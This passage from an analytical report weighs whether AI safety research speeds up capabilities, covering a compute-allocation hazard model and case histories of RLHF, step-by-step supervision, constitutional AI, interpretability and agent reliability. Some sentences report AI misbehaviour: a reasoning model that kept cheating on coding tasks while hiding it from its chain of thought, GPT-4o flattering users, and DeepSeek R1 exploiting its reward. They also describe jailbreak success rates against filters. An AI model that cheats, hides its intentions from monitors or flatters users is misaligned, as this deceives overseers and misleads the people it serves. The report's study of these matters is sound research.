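dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε,

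where K is the laboratory's total compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(F) reflects the help that more capable models give to researchers. Gan sets ε to ½, so halving the research share reduces the pace to about 71% and not to half. Compute doubles every six months, and φ rises tenfold by the end. Because compute keeps growing, a laboratory that halves its research share finishes only 4.1 months late.

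The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first part, h(F), is state risk. It builds up each month the laboratory uses a model of a given capability, because the model has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. The second part, step risk, comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes, so slower progress adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

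S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down both kinds of risk at every later date. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. With a 5% safety share, the laboratory adds 0.086 a month, so halving the hazard takes about eight months. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from studying models the laboratory has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up total learning by only about a fifth.

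The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the takeoff period. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%. The 75% is an assumption. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had offered it as a judgement, and fitted the hazard functions to reproduce it. All the probabilities that follow depend on this assumption.

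Gan's main example sets a service budget that lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. The regulator can then raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8% by cutting the customers' share to 35.2%, which lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the probability to 51.0% for the same loss of services, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later and early compute is worth less to customers.

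The regulator could take the compute from capability research instead. At the allocation in this example, a unit of safety compute then cuts 25% more hazard, because the shift also slows progress and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when the takeoff period ends. If customers can use all of that compute, they lose less when the safety compute comes from their own share, and if they can use none of it, they lose less when it comes from capability research.

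### When safety compute also speeds up research

The regulator has to commit to a division of compute before it knows how safety research works. Gan therefore considered 13 "technologies", or sets of assumptions about safety research and its effects, and looked for one fixed division that respects the budget and the deadline in all of them. For each technology, Gan compared the probability of a catastrophe under the fixed division with the lowest probability that a regulator who knew the technology could have reached. The chosen division minimizes the largest of these differences.

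If the budget is 11.5% and customers can use all the compute that becomes free at the end, the best fixed rule gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. The table gives the results in percentages, except in the last column, which uses percentage points.

| Assumption about safety research or danger | Risk at full speed | Risk under the fixed rule | Excess over an informed choice |
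|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00 | 58.05 | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92 | 96.75 | 0.00 |
| Half as productive | 93.54 | 88.38 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.11 | 30.71 | 0.00 |
| Productivity triples over the period | 77.93 | 62.49 | 0.00 |
| Knowledge loses value for stronger models | 87.37 | 77.08 | 0.00 |
| Learning also grows with total compute | 59.22 | 35.23 | 0.00 |
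| Safety compute also advances capability | 75.00 | 58.68 | 5.44 |
| Some danger remains afterwards | 95.60 | 84.68 | 0.00 |
| Full danger remains at first afterwards | 99.98 | 99.25 | 0.00 |
| Weak productivity, lost value and spillover | 98.64 | 98.06 | 0.24 |
| Half as productive, rising, with lost value | 96.71 | 94.46 | 0.00 |
| Learning grows with compute, and spillover | 59.22 | 36.18 | 5.90 |

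In the ten technologies without spillover, the regulator loses nothing by not knowing the technology. If customers can't use the compute that becomes free at the end, the best fixed rule is different, but the regulator still loses at most 0.15 points. The loss is so small because the regulator knows in advance how much customers will lose under each rule, and the ranking of the feasible rules hardly changes with the productivity of safety research. The outcome can still be terrible. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the fixed rule leaves a 96.75% chance of catastrophe, but no other feasible rule does better.

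The other three technologies include spillover, with Gan counting each unit of safety compute as 0.2 units of research compute, and the excess reaches 5.90 points. This figure measures a missed opportunity for the regulator to require more safety, because when safety work also speeds up research, the laboratory finishes sooner and customers lose less service.

Taking one percentage point of compute from customers lowers Gan's index of services by 0.39 units. One more point of compute for capability research is worth about 0.66 units to them, because they get better models and the free compute earlier. With spillover, each point of safety compute brings about a fifth of that benefit, or 0.13 units, which cuts the net loss by a third, to 0.26 units. A regulator who knew this could require more safety compute within the same budget and reduce the risk to about 53.2%. A regulator who doesn't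 know must stay within the budget even if there is no spillover, so it keeps the safety share at 14.5% and the risk is 58.68%.

Spillover itself slightly raises the probability of a catastrophe, from 58.05% to 58.68% under the same fixed rule. Where learning also grows with total compute, the probability rises from 35.23% to 36.18%. By Gan's equations, spillover makes the laboratory finish about six days earlier in the first case, so it has a little less safety knowledge when it reaches each dangerous level. It also spends less time at each level, which reduces state risk, but this effect is smaller in the baseline. Spillover would lower the hazard if safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, because waiting would then add exposure and teach the laboratory very little.

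In the baseline, technique spillover therefore raises risk, as some people worry, but only slightly. The extra safety compute lowers the risk by about 17 points, and spillover adds back 0.63 points, under 4% of the reduction. Near the customer-funded allocation, one more percentage point of safety compute lowers H by 0.033, and one more point of research compute raises it by 0.008. Safety work would therefore do net harm only if it advanced capability more than about four times as much per unit of compute as capability research does. Gan does not draw this conclusion, which is a rough extrapolation from small changes.

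Some safety methods might still exceed that mark. Gan ties spillover to the amount of compute, but a technique can take little compute to discover and then speed up work across the whole industry. RLHF may be an example. The model has only one laboratory, so it cannot represent a method that leaks to competitors. In reality, competitors could use such a method to shorten the 12 months that the regulator has to spare.

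### Racing laboratories and untested assumptions

The regulator in this model spends every saving on safety because Gan assumes its only aim is to reduce the risk, but racing laboratories have other aims. In the paper on prizes, Gan uses nearly the same takeoff model with three laboratories and lets each choose how much compute to spend on capability research. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the added danger. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research shares. Forcing every laboratory to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%, while the common rule lowers it to 4.1%. If these figures are roughly right, the speed that laboratories choose matters far more than the few days that safety work might accidentally add or remove.

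The same paper finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. Publishing a single safety technique would not have this effect, since the laboratories would still compete over everything else, but it would not give any of them a lead either.

The productivity of safety research has no better empirical basis than the 75%. Gan chose its value so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of a catastrophe to 40%, which is Gan's interpretation of another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan (2026) acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this productivity in units of hazard. According to that paper, a regulator could keep the monthly risk to about 1% and the delay to 12 months only if safety research were at least 57% as productive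 as the fitted value.

Gan also tries lowering the full-speed figure to 25%, which reduces the risk under customer-funded safety from 57.7% to 16.3%. This does not change the ranking of the compute sources, because the ranking depends on ratios of hazard. The spillover strength of 0.2 is also an assumption. Gan reran the comparison in 12 variants of the model with different parameter values. The loss from not knowing the technology was at most 1.13 points without spillover and between 7.2 and 10.7 points with it, so the contrast between the two cases is more robust than any single figure.

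Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the laboratory does, so in the model a more dependable product brings in no extra revenue to buy chips. The results therefore cover technique spillover but not the deployment effect, which might be much larger than six days.

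## Safety techniques that became product and capability techniques

Gan's model leaves out cheap methods that spread through the whole industry, such as RLHF. Safety researchers made RLHF work on video games and simulated robots in 2017, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022. The histories of RLHF and a few other methods show what the researchers wanted and what companies did with the results. They are much weaker evidence about how much later companies would have done the same without that research, which is what most of the argument about RLHF concerns.

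### How RLHF became a product technique

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward. A robot that has to scramble an egg may score well on a simple formula without doing what its owner wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) linked this difficulty to fears that AI systems will pursue goals that don't match human values. It proposed that the system learn its goal from people's judgements of its behaviour. The paper also justified this approach on engineering grounds, because it would make reinforcement learning useful for many more tasks.

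In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to score behaviour so that its scores predict these choices:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that a person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The system practises to raise its score while people keep comparing new clips, which corrects the reward model where the system has found a way to exploit it. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over a typical pair, and at most five hours of their time was enough for most of the tasks. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a trick that is hard to capture in a formula.

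Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier papers, from 2011 to 2016, on learning from human ratings or rankings, and say that their algorithm takes its basic approach from previous work. Their contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) writes that he wanted to try RLHF on language models straight away, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI under Geoffrey Irving finished a first version in 2019. Christiano then led a follow-up on summarising text, which he thought was good enough for use in products. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), the paper on that follow-up, reported that people preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a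 model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Some of the team began to apply the method to OpenAI's commercial models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had learned to predict the next word on a web page, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the model's own outputs. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then trained the imitation-trained model further to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

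The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Results on other safety measures were mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer without that request, and far more when the prompt asked for toxic text. It was also no less biased than GPT-3.

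The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", which this report calls a safety tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some next-word training back into the last stage of training. The final version beat GPT-3 on one of these tests, predicting how everyday situations continue, but still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading comprehension tests.

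If benchmark scores define general capabilities, InstructGPT was slightly less capable than GPT-3. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that, for their customers' tasks, RLHF made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did. The final training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second), under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. They concluded that improving the alignment of existing models was, at that time, a better investment than training larger ones. This was equally good news for a safety team that wanted companies to adopt its methods and a company that wanted a better product. They also noted that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse.

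OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022. It trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method, adding conversations to the data, and released it that November. UBS analysts estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023.

Companies still use RLHF in training chatbots, though developers have changed the method. Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford published in 2023, uses the same human comparisons without a separate reward model. Optimising for approval has also created a reliability problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company attributed part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

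### Did research on RLHF do net harm?

Christiano still defends his work on RLHF. He mainly argues that researchers can't make much progress on the hard problems of alignment until someone has solved the basic ones. RLHF should eventually fail when people can no longer tell good results from bad, for instance because the system has learned to mislead them. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to weren't interested in such failures, because they thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He hoped a working version would persuade them to look for fixes. Several proposed fixes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same training methods.

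He doesn't think the work accelerated AI by much. He argues that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" in early 2023, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also argues that as RLHF becomes more important commercially, it becomes more certain that somebody else would have developed it. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

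Christiano also doubts that a delay would have helped. He argues that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realized how capable the systems were. He thinks most useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so an extra year with weak systems is worth less than it seems. One commenter replied that it would be better still if people realized this and then collectively decided not to rush. That is true, but the absence of RLHF would not bring about that decision.

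Critics also argue that RLHF creates false assurance by covering up problems. Christiano answers that researchers can still train and study models without it, and that companies facing visible failures would otherwise use many other patches. He considers it unrealistic to expect that leaving superficial problems unfixed would force companies to find deep solutions.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was the main critic in the discussion that followed. He thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first called this unreasonable, but he agreed that a rise of 2% to 5% was plausible once it was clear that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which Habryka put at $200 billion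 to $500 billion for 2023.

Christiano estimated that such a rise would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly into AGI and so count for three to five times as much as average spending on AI, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race altogether. His multiplier, which he said was a guess, explains much of the gap, since applying it to Christiano's one or two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks.

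These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would come to at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained by imitating good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its being free, easy to use and built for conversation, at a time when most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

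Two comparisons partly test whether imitation was an adequate substitute. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had learned only from the contractors' written answers, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. That rate doesn't show how many customers would have avoided the imitation-trained model. OpenAI also sold two successive models, one trained to imitate highly rated outputs and the next trained with full RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, while another commenter had found the older one unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT much better. This comparison is less clear because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

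In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and insulted some of its users. Habryka argued that if Microsoft had trained Sydney by imitation, as one forum writer guessed, then the next best alternative to RLHF had produced a commercially unviable product. Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older imitation-trained models didn't. Nobody in the discussion had firm information about the training. One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and much more to prevent bad ones. If that's right, RLHF's commercial contribution was mainly reliability, and comparisons of average quality would understate that contribution.

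The other dispute was about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have found this method or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if people had convinced him that it was removing a commercial bottleneck. Habryka wanted evidence of RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano, and there is little of it. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) names ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude as applications, but Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he worked on Sparrow, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Companies that adopted RLHF later could copy a published recipe, so their adoption doesn't show how soon they would have found it unaided.

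Christiano concedes some of his critics' points about the benefits of RLHF. He had expected the more ambitious methods that build on it to start working with fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger than he thought. Most follow-up work did not succeed with GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale. This weakens his strongest argument, because starting early on RLHF is less useful if the methods that build on it have to wait for larger models.

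The worst estimate in this exchange is therefore about four months, for ChatGPT as a whole. That is significant, but much smaller than the differences between forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Habryka was at least as worried about Google and Microsoft joining the race as a result, since they may be less careful and harder to regulate than the smaller laboratories. Someone replied that large companies often welcome regulation that burdens their smaller competitors. These concerns are hard to express as a number of weeks.

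Christiano asks RLHF researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, and he rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is by definition progress on alignment. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, show how weak the justification can be. They found that RLHF works much better if it sends each question to the most expert of several simulated teachers. On one task, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, the average reward rose from 259 to 890. An appendix was supposed to explain how the work reduces existential risk. It begins with a reason that a product team could also give, that progress "may generically improve our capability to train ML models using human feedback".

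### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and rewarding it for the answer reinforces that reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, tested judging every step instead. They were motivated by safety as well as mathematics. Rewarding steps that people endorse should produce reasoning that people can follow, while rewarding only results might teach a system to exploit flaws in how people check them.

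Contractors labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 machine-written solutions to mathematics problems. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. One doubtful step can therefore greatly lower a solution's score. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.60, but nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give 0.18. The researchers then had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest score.

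A reward model trained on feedback for each reasoning step solved 78.2% of 500 competition-style math problems. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right solved 72.4%, and taking the most common answer solved 69.6%. The gap between the two reward models was wider on 224 recent science and mathematics exam questions that differed from the training problems, where they solved 72.9% and 63.8%. "Let's Verify Step by Step" (Lightman et al.) describes the method as having a negative alignment tax, since the safer way of training also gave better results. Under this report's definitions, that makes it a capabilities externality, at least in mathematics.

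Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published a similar comparison on easier school problems six months before OpenAI did. They found that rewarding final answers gave about as many correct answers as rewarding steps and took less labelling. But feedback on steps mattered for the quality of the reasoning. In their best system, 3.4% of the solutions with a right answer contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

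Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, became the main route to better performance from late 2024. The documented evidence that step-by-step supervision led to them is weaker than the resemblance between the two suggests. OpenAI said that it had trained o1, its first such model, with large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, but did not say whether it rewarded individual steps. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Lightman's mathematics team had been instrumental in the company's reasoning models. That links the two through people and experience more than through the published method.

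The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a fuller account of its R1 model in January 2025. It mainly rewarded correct final answers, and it listed step-by-step reward models among its failed attempts. Steps were hard to define and to judge automatically, and the model learned to exploit the reward. DeepSeek returned to a related idea in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, which learns to grade entire proofs for rigour, because a correct final answer doesn't show that a proof is sound. DeepSeek reports that the model reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

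In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a reasoning model for writing down plans to cheat on coding tasks, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. They advised developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought, so that people can keep reading it for warning signs. This doesn't contradict the results of Lightman and colleagues, who rewarded correct mathematics rather than the absence of suspicious thoughts. But the technique Lightman and colleagues published partly for its safety benefits now needs more care on safety grounds, and a simpler method that safety researchers had hoped to avoid has overtaken its capability gains.

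Step-by-step supervision probably brought forward good performance on mathematics by some months. DeepMind was doing nearly the same thing, and later work depended mainly on rewards for final answers.

### Feedback from AI instead of people

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and reading harmful text all day is unpleasant. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried to replace many of those judgements in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They also wanted to avoid the evasive refusals that earlier harmlessness training had produced, and to make the rules explicit, because no one can tell what values a model has learned by looking at tens of thousands of human comparisons.

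Bai and colleagues wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". The model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote them. It was then trained to imitate the rewritten answers. In the next stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, the resulting assistant was less harmful than one trained with human feedback alone, and it explained its objections instead of dodging the question. Bai and colleagues noted that the method was dual-use, because needing less human feedback also makes it easier to train harmful systems.

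Nothing in the second stage is specific to safety. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested AI feedback on ordinary tasks. In summarisation, people preferred the model trained with AI feedback to a model without such training 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human feedback. For helpful conversation the figures were 63% and 64%. Lee's team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Anthropic's competitor DeepSeek said in its December 2024 report on its V3 model that it had used the constitutional approach, with V3's own votes as feedback, and that this had significantly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations.

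The Anthropic paper probably didn't bring the method forward by much. In the same month, Yizhong Wang and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, published *Self-Instruct*, which used GPT-3 to write its own training tasks. They wanted to make models more useful without expensive human data. Once language models were good enough to judge and write text, using them in place of contractors was an obvious way to save money. The idea of a written set of principles was more distinctive, and it has had less effect on capabilities. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which explains the reasons for Claude's values and is used to help generate its training data.

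### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. One fear is that people will use that understanding to build better networks. The LessWrong post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* offered the first concrete example, a language-model design called H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos") that researchers led by Daniel Fu and Tri Dao published in December 2022.

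The usual design, the transformer, uses an operation called attention that compares every word with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. H3 largely replaces attention with a "state space model", which carries a running summary forward, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the length. Doubling the text roughly doubles the computation, whereas with attention it would quadruple.

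In 2022, Anthropic published an interpretability study of "induction heads", parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears. Fu, Dao and colleagues report using small artificial tasks based on this behaviour to find out why state space models lagged behind attention, and then designing H3 to do well on them. The Hyena paper, which introduced a successor to H3 in early 2023, also says that interpretability work inspired the tasks that guided the design.

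But the findings supplied a diagnostic test, while H3's design came from research unrelated to safety. H3 is named after HiPPO, a mathematical technique from that research for compressing a history into a fixed amount of memory. Without the study of induction heads, H3's developers would still have learned from ordinary benchmarks that their models were falling short, although perhaps not why.

One commenter on the post observed that earlier papers had also credited interpretability for their advances, but to his knowledge none of those advances had reached a state-of-the-art model. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks work less well than simply making the networks larger. He cautioned against taking too much comfort from this, because so few advances of any kind survive that a single one inspired by interpretability could have a large effect.

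That assessment now needs a qualification, because a family of architectures with some connection to interpretability has reached the market, mostly in models that compete on speed and cost. Mamba, a state space model that Dao and Albert Gu published in December 2023, was tested on an induction-heads task, among others. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, the first of which came out that December, combine Mamba layers with attention. Interpretability probably deserves very little credit for this success, since a test task is easy to replace.

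More broadly, critics in the discussion expected any general insight into neural networks to go mainly into capabilities, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and more people work on it. One of them pointed out that more papers had tried to use interpretability for new capabilities than for new alignment methods. He recommended narrow work on how models represent values, and contrasted the broad study of transformers with a project that steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity.

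Someone replied that new knowledge may help less with an easy goal. If there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add little, while alignment could gain a great deal from its first good method. Another researcher thought the field was still far from producing anything dangerous and that drawing capabilities researchers into interpretability would itself be a gain. The record so far fits this more relaxed view, but it fits equally well with interpretability having had little effect on anything yet.

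### Defences that stayed in the safety field

Some safety methods, such as adversarial training, have spread without visibly improving general capabilities. In adversarial training, developers train image classifiers on pictures subtly altered to fool them, to make them resist such attacks. In the 2017 work that established the method, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT raised accuracy under a strong attack from almost nothing to about 46% on a standard set of small pictures, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95% to 87%. Later researchers narrowed that gap with more data and larger models, but researchers don't usually train image classifiers this way just to improve ordinary accuracy.

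The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a filter that screens for attempts to extract dangerous information. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described filters of this kind, called "constitutional classifiers", in 2025. In their tests with synthetic prompts, 86% of attempts to get round the restrictions succeeded against an unprotected model, and 4.4% against a protected one. The filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24% and led it to refuse harmless requests slightly more often. A version Anthropic researchers described in January 2026 needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a simpler filter they used for comparison. The filters don't make the underlying model better at reasoning or coding.

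The filters do make a model easier to release. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it introduced stricter safeguards that included these filters. Without safeguards it trusted, Anthropic's own policy would have required it to hold the model back. A method with almost no technique spillover can therefore still have a deployment effect, which a search for new capabilities in the method would miss.

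### What case histories can and cannot show

People discuss RLHF because ChatGPT succeeded, but they rarely study how much forgotten safety methods sped up AI progress, so the well-known cases overstate the risk of an average project. If RLHF brought powerful AI forward by eight weeks and 49 comparable methods had no such effect, the average across all 50 would be about one day. That average would be reassuring to someone who funds all 50, but less so to a researcher with reason to think her own method is the unusual one.

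It is hard, though perhaps not impossible, to know in advance which safety method will become a product or capability technique. Habryka says he argued for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck. His critics answered that if that were true, companies would already be working on it. Their argument was reasonable but turned out to be a poor guide. However, this is only one remembered prediction, and there is no list of other safety methods for which people gave the same warning and were wrong.

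Estimates of timing also depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Christiano and Habryka knew the field well and agreed on most of the facts, yet their estimates for ChatGPT differed by a factor of between 2 and 16. Publication makes timing even harder to estimate, because any later use of a published method might be a copy. The best remaining evidence comes from groups that reached similar ideas at about the same time, before they could have learned much from each other.

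By that standard, commercial developers would probably have found AI feedback and step-by-step supervision within a year or so. This is less clear for RLHF on large language models. The general idea had been in print since at least 2011, and Google had already trained models to follow instructions by imitation. But in the five years between the backflipping robot and ChatGPT, the laboratories that made RLHF work on language models were mostly ones that people from the original project had joined. If companies would have developed it eventually anyway, that reduces the credit for RLHF as much as the blame. Even then, the delay could have been a few months or a few years, and the histories don't show which.

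## Does better reliability bring wider deployment and more investment?

Like Anthropic's filters, reliability research could get a product to more customers without making it more intelligent. That would speed up AI development only if unreliability now limits use or delays releases, and the extra revenue funds capability research that would not otherwise happen.

### Does unreliability keep customers away?

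An agent that succeeds at a task on 70% of independent attempts has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times. Rabanser and colleagues found this kind of gap in all 15 models they tested. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take similar actions each time but in a different order, and their running costs varied widely. They coped well with software faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

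The improvement in calibration is less useful to a buyer than it sounds. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured whether agents were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Recent models had generally improved at this on customer-service tasks but not on general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest were worse.

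Faulty tests caused some of the apparent unreliability. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original benchmark's 50 customer-service tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Nearly every agent looked safer and more predictable on those 26 than on the full set, though consistency didn't reliably improve. The scores rose because errors in the answer key had caused some confident, correct work to be marked wrong.

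METR, an organisation that compares AI systems with skilled people, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes in four out of five. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes for the most advanced model when it was written. In January 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, about 4.6 times as long. The comparison is rough because the paper does not name its model and METR later lowered some of its recent figures by up to a fifth.

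METR fits a curve in which the odds of success are (H/t)^b, where H is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and b sets how fast success falls off. With a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, b is about 0.91. A buyer who needs 95% success could then hand over tasks of up to about 13 minutes, and one who needs 99% could hand over tasks of up to about 2 minutes. Such curves are least trustworthy at the extremes, and newer models manage longer tasks, but how useful a system is clearly depends heavily on the success rate the buyer needs.

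It is harder to find out how many buyers stay away for this reason. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Their main results cover 86 systems already in use or on trial. "Core Technical Performance" was the top development priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main bottleneck.

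The answers don't fully support that conclusion. "Core Technical Performance" covered reliability, robustness and scalability, so some of the 38% may have been thinking of systems that couldn't handle enough users. The survey also recruited people through agent conferences, an online course and professional networks, and kept only those whose systems had reached at least a trial. A company that gave up on agents because they made too many mistakes would not appear in the results.

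The Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern, has a different weakness. Its category combined false statements, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them, and people who worry about these problems may still use AI every day. The best evidence on companies that don't use AI would be an official survey that asks them why. When the US Census Bureau asked between September 2023 and February 2024, the most common reason was that AI did not apply to the business. Few companies could buy a capable agent then, so the answer may have changed. Consultancies also survey executives about the obstacles to adopting AI, but they sell help with those obstacles.

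The interviews by Pan and colleagues better show how companies use agents they don't fully trust. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams give the agent a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting it plan its own work. One team's agent can investigate faults in a live computer system and write bug reports, but cannot change anything. Other teams test an agent's changes in an isolated copy first. Just over half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, who are better placed to notice an error before it does damage.

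These companies have already bought the product, and unreliability limits how much they let it do. If agents made fewer mistakes, companies would probably start by letting them work longer without supervision, including on some tasks they now withhold. Agents would then be used more and checked less, a combination that makes false assurance dangerous.

Unreliability also slows the spread of new models. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that an upgrade could break a working agent because they had fitted their instructions and tests to the old model's behaviour, so they kept the old model running alongside the new one. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software-engineering agent developers, also lists instability after model updates among the main difficulties. Fifteen of its 20 participants worked at large technology companies, so smaller firms may have other problems.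 Research that kept an agent's behaviour steady from one model to the next would help companies move to stronger models sooner.

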